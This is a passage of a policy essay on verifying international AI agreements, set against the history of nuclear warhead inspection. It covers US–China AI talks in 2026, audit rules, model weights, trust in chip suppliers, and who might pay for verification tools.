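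Later that week the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and to hold a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a phrase that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both. By mid-November they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

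After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. He mentioned no way of checking this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge resembles the promises Bush and Gorbachev made about nonstrategic warheads in 1991. It would be very hard to verify, because the methods described above track large data centres over months, while an officer approves or rejects a strike inside a command post, perhaps in seconds, with software that may need only a few chips.

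Britain wants a broader agreement, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The checks would presumably be on developers, since the public outline does not mention governments inspecting one another. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before passing its own AI law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says American reservations and a tight timetable will make reaching it difficult.

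In the United States, six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Measure | What it asks for | Who would check |
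|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Warnings about serious incidents | No checks announced |
| US–China military pledge | Human involvement in major military decisions | No checks announced |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Human control, incident reports, safety checks | Independent checkers, not yet specified |
| White House accord | Safety teams and audits at six companies | Auditors hired by the companies |
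| Illinois law | Annual audits of large developers | Independent auditors |

None of these measures requires one state to check another's claims. There is therefore less demand for AI verification than there was for warhead verification, which Washington at least requested in the 1990s and again in 2020. But talks on AI have barely begun. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, dates the first dialogue to September 2026. Washington and Moscow first agreed to inspections of missile bases 15 years after SALT I.

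The incident channel could create some demand for verification. If Beijing reported that one of its models had caused a serious cyberattack and that engineers had shut it down, US officials would want to know whether they really had. Those officials might be the first to ask for one of these methods.

### Model weights and warhead designs

The most valuable secret in an AI data centre is usually a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, whereas someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory. A careless inspection could therefore do more immediate damage in a data centre than in a warhead plant.

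An AI model's weights are a computer file, and cryptography works well on files. A developer could give inspectors a short code calculated from the weights, much like the codes in Perry's warhead declarations. Inspectors could later use it to confirm that the developer had tested that same model, without seeing the weights. A warhead has no such code, so the weapons laboratories had to make do with radiation templates.

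The law is also more flexible for AI than for warheads. Only the government can release Restricted Data, but private companies own most AI secrets and can usually decide what to show an auditor. Export controls may, however, limit what they can show a foreigner. Some companies publish their models, and Roytburg notes that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. The weights of a published model are no longer secret, although its training data and code may still be.

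Concern about trade secrets has not stopped nuclear inspections of civilian plants. Baker writes that Japan pressed for especially strict rules to keep the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors from passing on what they saw. He quotes an agency report that found no substantiated leak of inspection information since 1970. The agency was judging its own record, but it also said that no inspected government had complained of a leak.

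Military work is much harder to accommodate. A data centre that trains commercial models might also analyse satellite images or plan cyberattacks, and inspectors accounting for all its computing would have to account for that work too. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the host has other secrets at the inspected site. Governments could exempt military data centres, but that would leave the same kind of gap in the treaty that New START left for warheads in bunkers.

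A temporary exemption might do less harm. Baker points out that START I let either side suspend almost the whole inspection system while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. A similar clause for data centres would stop most inspections for a few weeks, but training a large model usually takes months, so inspectors could still examine the rest of the run.

Secrecy is likely to be a smaller obstacle for commercial AI models than it has been for warheads, though it may be just as large for military AI systems.

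### Who designs, makes and inspects the chips

Under a warhead treaty, the host would probably supply the measuring device, and the inspector would worry that the host had rigged it. Under an AI agreement, who supplies the device, and therefore who worries about rigging, depends on whose data centre it is.

Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the leading AI chips. If inspectors relied on security features in those chips, American inspectors in China would be using technology from their own country, and their Chinese hosts would have reason to fear a hidden function that copied their data or switched the chips off. Chinese inspectors in the United States would be much worse off, because the host country would have designed the chips as well as owning and guarding them. China is also developing its own chips, but American inspectors would have no more reason to trust those than Chinese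 inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's.

The researchers include "untrusted suppliers" in their table of weaknesses, and much of their technical agenda is meant to work around such suppliers. They propose open designs for the security features and a way of scanning a finished chip to check that it matches its published design. Neither was ready in 2025. Network taps and sensors avoid part of the problem because both sides can design and examine them together, as Britain and Norway did with their information barrier. Technicians can also add some versions to existing data centres.

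Inspectors of AI chips would have one advantage in the sheer number of chips. No government would build devices for measuring warheads in such numbers. Suppose a host alters 3,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre to do undeclared work. If inspectors take apart 100 at random, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip. If they recognise an altered chip only one time in five, their chance of catching the host falls to about 45 percent, but they can raise it by taking apart more chips.

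As with warhead detectors, though, random selection doesn't help if the designer put the hidden function in every copy.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi were on good terms in late 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes their third meeting of the year, at which Trump said the United States and China would never have a problem as long as he and Xi were in charge. They planned to meet again in Miami in December.

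AI was one of the main disagreements between the United States and China. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

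Xi's call for coordination commits him to very little, so it does not show that China wants verification and the United States is blocking it. Chinese officials could argue, as they do about nuclear weapons, that the country that is behind should not have to accept limits first, since a limit agreed now might lock in the American lead. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep that lead. Russia had a similar complaint in the 1990s about the American reserve of warheads, and better inspection methods would not have settled that complaint.

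Friendly relations could reduce the demand for checks, as they seem to have done in 2002. A president who trusts his counterpart may see little reason to spend months negotiating access to data centres. An agreement on AI probably needs governments that get along well enough to hold detailed talks but are suspicious enough to think inspections are worth the trouble.

### Are engineers and negotiators waiting for each other again?

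Engineers and negotiators seem to have waited for each other over warhead detectors. This should be less of a problem for AI verification, at least at first. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors need to know which models, data and code a developer used, and that this information is much the same under almost any rule. Researchers can work on that without knowing whether a treaty will require safety tests, limit computing or ban some kinds of military model.

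The same problem arises with hardware. Somebody has to persuade chip companies to build the new security features into their products, and a company is unlikely to redesign its best chip for an agreement that does not exist. Owners might also have to replace chips that lack the features. Engineers would need to know how large a project the treaty covers and how many false alarms governments would tolerate before they could decide how accurate the power meters must be.

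AI also changes much faster than warheads do. A template system that worked on an American warhead in 1997 would probably still work on one of the same type today, but a network tap built for the chips of 2025 may be of little use by the time governments start negotiating. Someone would therefore have to keep paying for these tools to be updated. Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing, would last longer because they do not depend on particular chips.

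### Would anyone buy the tools without a treaty?

AI verification research may have customers that warhead research lacked. If so, companies and regulators could pay for the tools until governments wanted them for a treaty. The Pantex and Oak Ridge plants did use radiation templates to keep track of their own weapon parts, but two government plants are a very small market.

Companies that rent computing power from data centres are the most obvious customers. They want assurance that a chip will run only approved software and that the data centre's owner cannot read their data. Baker and colleagues note that some chip features of this kind are already common because they improve cybersecurity. But these customers trust the chip's manufacturer and mainly want protection from hackers and the data centre's staff. A treaty inspector would also have to worry about the manufacturer and a government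 that could study the chips in its own laboratories for years.

Auditors are another possible market. An auditor hired under the White House accord or the Illinois law may need to confirm that the model a company tested is the one it released, which is part of what a treaty inspector would do. Regular audits would also train people and create precedents. But an auditor works within one legal system, where a company that lies may face lawsuits or regulators and its staff can testify, so the auditor can often rely on documents and interviews. Few auditors would pay for tamper-proof sensors, and even fewer would search for a secret data centre.

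The third possible customer is a government that wants to sell chips abroad without helping a rival's military. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace some of its bans on whole countries, and American companies would earn more. Of the three, this comes closest to what a treaty would need, because one state would be checking what happens inside another. It resembles the uranium deal of the 1990s, except that China would accept monitoring in return for chips instead of cash.

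In late 2026 there was little sign of such a bargain. Washington was tightening its restrictions, not offering to trade them for inspections. The most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, and AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that few Chinese orders had come in because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind". If he is right, American chips will remain attractive for some time. But a Chinese company will accept monitoring only if the monitored chip is considerably better than the domestic one, so the offer becomes less attractive as Chinese chips improve.

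These customers will quite likely use some of the research. They will pay mainly for tools that protect data and confirm what a developer declares. They have much less reason to pay for ways to find hidden data centres or for chips that two hostile governments can trust, though a treaty would depend heavily on both.

### Should the methods come first?

The case for developing verification methods now is that they take years to develop, while political opportunities can be brief. Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, could make rival governments cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. The amount of research done beforehand would determine whether governments had "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies" to choose from. The test ban supports this view, because its negotiators could build on a monitoring network that seismologists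 had already tested.

The case against this research is that methods go unused without demand, as the warhead research has. Some of the AI research takes political will for granted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explicitly assumes "substantial political will", and adds that the United States might not need an agreement if export controls and strong security preserved its lead. Assuming political will is a reasonable way to limit a technical study, but in the warhead case, political will was usually what was missing.

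Both arguments are partly right, because they address different questions. The warhead record is good evidence that research does not create demand. It is much weaker evidence on whether research is worth having when demand appears, because the two governments never got as far as choosing a method for verifying warheads. If the chance of a serious AI agreement in the next decade is even one in ten, a few tens of millions of dollars a year seems a reasonable price for having a verification method ready. The United States spent about $70 million on warhead verification projects over six years, with much less reason to expect a treaty soon.

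The record is more useful for deciding what kind of research to do. Unlike the weapons laboratories, the seismologists had diplomats to report to, and after 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency could act quickly because it already had inspectors and unused powers. For AI, this favours trials with the people who would have to run or accept an inspection. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes with companies and government AI institutes, and for teams that try to defeat the proposed methods.

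Two friendly countries could run such a trial now, each inspecting one of the other's data centres, with one team told to cheat. Britain and Norway did not need a treaty to find out how hard it was to trust a green light on the measuring equipment, and they learned the most when the hosts stopped being helpful.
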